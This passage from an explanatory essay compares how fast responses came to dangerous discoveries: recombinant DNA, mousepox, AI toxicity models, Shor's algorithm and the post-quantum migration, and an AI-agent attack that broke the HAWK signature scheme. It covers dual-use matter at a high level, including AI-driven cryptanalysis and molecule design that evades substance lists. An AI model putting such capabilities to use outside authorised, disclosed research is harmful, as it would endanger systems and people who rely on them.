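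One reason to regulate manufacture is that a state can inspect suppliers more easily than calculations. Another is that a ban on toxicity models would harm medicine, which needs them to keep poisons out of drugs. But the controls on ingredients depend partly on lists of known substances, and a model that proposes new molecules may find one that can be made without any of them.

### Shor's algorithm

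In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers efficiently. Much of the world's encryption depended on the assumption that nobody could do this, and Shor's method would also break the main alternatives of the time. But it needed a large, reliable quantum computer, which nobody knew how to build.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced in August 2015 that it would move to codes that resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, about thirty years after Shor's discovery. The replacement had only begun, and a NIST draft of November 2024 would allow the vulnerable methods until 2035.

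Some of the twenty-one-year wait before 2015 was sensible, although it looks negligent. Replacement codes chosen in 1995 would have relied on mathematics that few people had tried to break. Banks, browsers, phones and passports all used the old codes, and their owners would have had to pay immediately for protection against a machine that might never exist.

Waiting has a hidden cost, however, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine arrives. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the code, and Z the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. The owner is already too late if

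X + Y > Z

If a government file must stay secret for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes ten, the government has to start 35 years before the first quantum computer arrives. If it finishes in 2035, a file it encrypted with the old code in 2034 must stay secret until 2059, and no outsider can say whether that is safe. Governments therefore need to replace their encryption well before the first quantum computer exists. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are less urgent because nobody can forge them with a machine that does not exist yet.

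### HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes that quantum computers could not break. One candidate, HAWK, survived two years of expert review and in May 2026 was among the third-round candidates in NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a cryptographer's slides, notes that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a scheme NIST had already chosen.

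A researcher at Anthropic who did not specialize in the relevant mathematics then set Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents read the literature and ran experiments. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The attack exploited a symmetry that earlier researchers had known would be dangerous if anyone could find it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, though they were much weaker than their designers had believed.

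HAWK came with a mathematical proof that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a certain puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof was correct. But the designers had overestimated how hard the puzzle was, and the attack solved it directly.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. But Anthropic had already shared the attack with them in June, so they withdrew HAWK between 29 and 58 days after learning of it. They spent some of that time helping to verify the result, and Anthropic thanked them for this help (The Hacker News, 2026).

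That was still very fast compared with three decades, mainly because nobody was using HAWK, so no browser or bank had to change anything. Doubling the key size would have restored the security, but small size was much of HAWK's appeal, so the designers would have had little reason to defend a larger version. NIST had published other signature standards in 2024 and was still considering more candidates. *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026), a February discussion on NIST's mailing list, names several other schemes from the same mathematical family that also have smaller signatures than the current standard.

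Withdrawal meant that the designers lost years of work and a chance at a world standard. NIST lost its only remaining candidate from that family in the additional round, and people who work with slow smart cards and passport readers lost a promising option. But these were things people had hoped to have, whereas replacing the codes that Shor's algorithm threatened means changing systems that billions of people already depend on.

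HAWK also failed in a process designed to find failures, so no new rule was needed. NIST publishes candidates so that others will attack them, and an earlier one, SIKE, had been broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw in a cryptographic scheme that is already in use, and has no settled answer. The question may soon be practical, since The Hacker News reports that on a new benchmark, five AI models each broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes in its harder tier.

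### What shortened the lag

| Case | Restraint by the researchers | Official response | Time to that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Pause from July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Mousepox, 2001 | None that delayed others | Advisory board, 2004; government-wide policy, 2012 | 3 years; 11 years |
| AI drug discovery, 2022 | Details withheld, access restricted | Monitoring group ordered in 2026, computational work still allowed | 4 years |
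| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | None possible, since the method was public | NSA announcement, 2015; standards, 2024 | 21 years; almost 30 years |
| HAWK, June 2026 | Withdrawn by its designers on 29 July | None needed | 1 to 2 months, to withdrawal |

The table compares different kinds of response, from an advisory board to a finished standard, and the cases are famous ones rather than a representative sample. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest some causes.

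How widely the vulnerable technology was already used mattered most in cryptography. The same community and standards body took decades to respond in one case and weeks in the other. The comparison is imperfect because there was also no machine that could run Shor's attack, so the danger was not immediate. Governments would have moved faster if it had been, but they would still have had to invent and install replacements.

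Scientists and governments also responded faster when a few people controlled what happened next. HAWK's designers could withdraw their own submission, and NIH could attach conditions to most of the funding for recombinant DNA research. Nobody had comparable control over drug-discovery software. The mousepox researchers could have withheld their results, but they could not have stopped other laboratories from making the same discovery.

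Clear evidence also helped. Anyone could run the HAWK attack and see it produce a key. At about the same time, Anthropic found a second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, but nobody could run it because it needed an impossible amount of data. The model took a week to find this attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The mousepox result was more open to dispute because nobody could responsibly test whether it applied to people.

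The biologists of 1974, however, stopped their experiments with almost no clear evidence of danger, because they expected to resume soon and lose little by waiting. They also moved quickly because they dealt only with accidents in their own laboratories, which they could control. Scientists and governments did not take up the harder question of deliberate misuse until the mousepox virus experiment, and American rules on it were still changing half a century after Asilomar.
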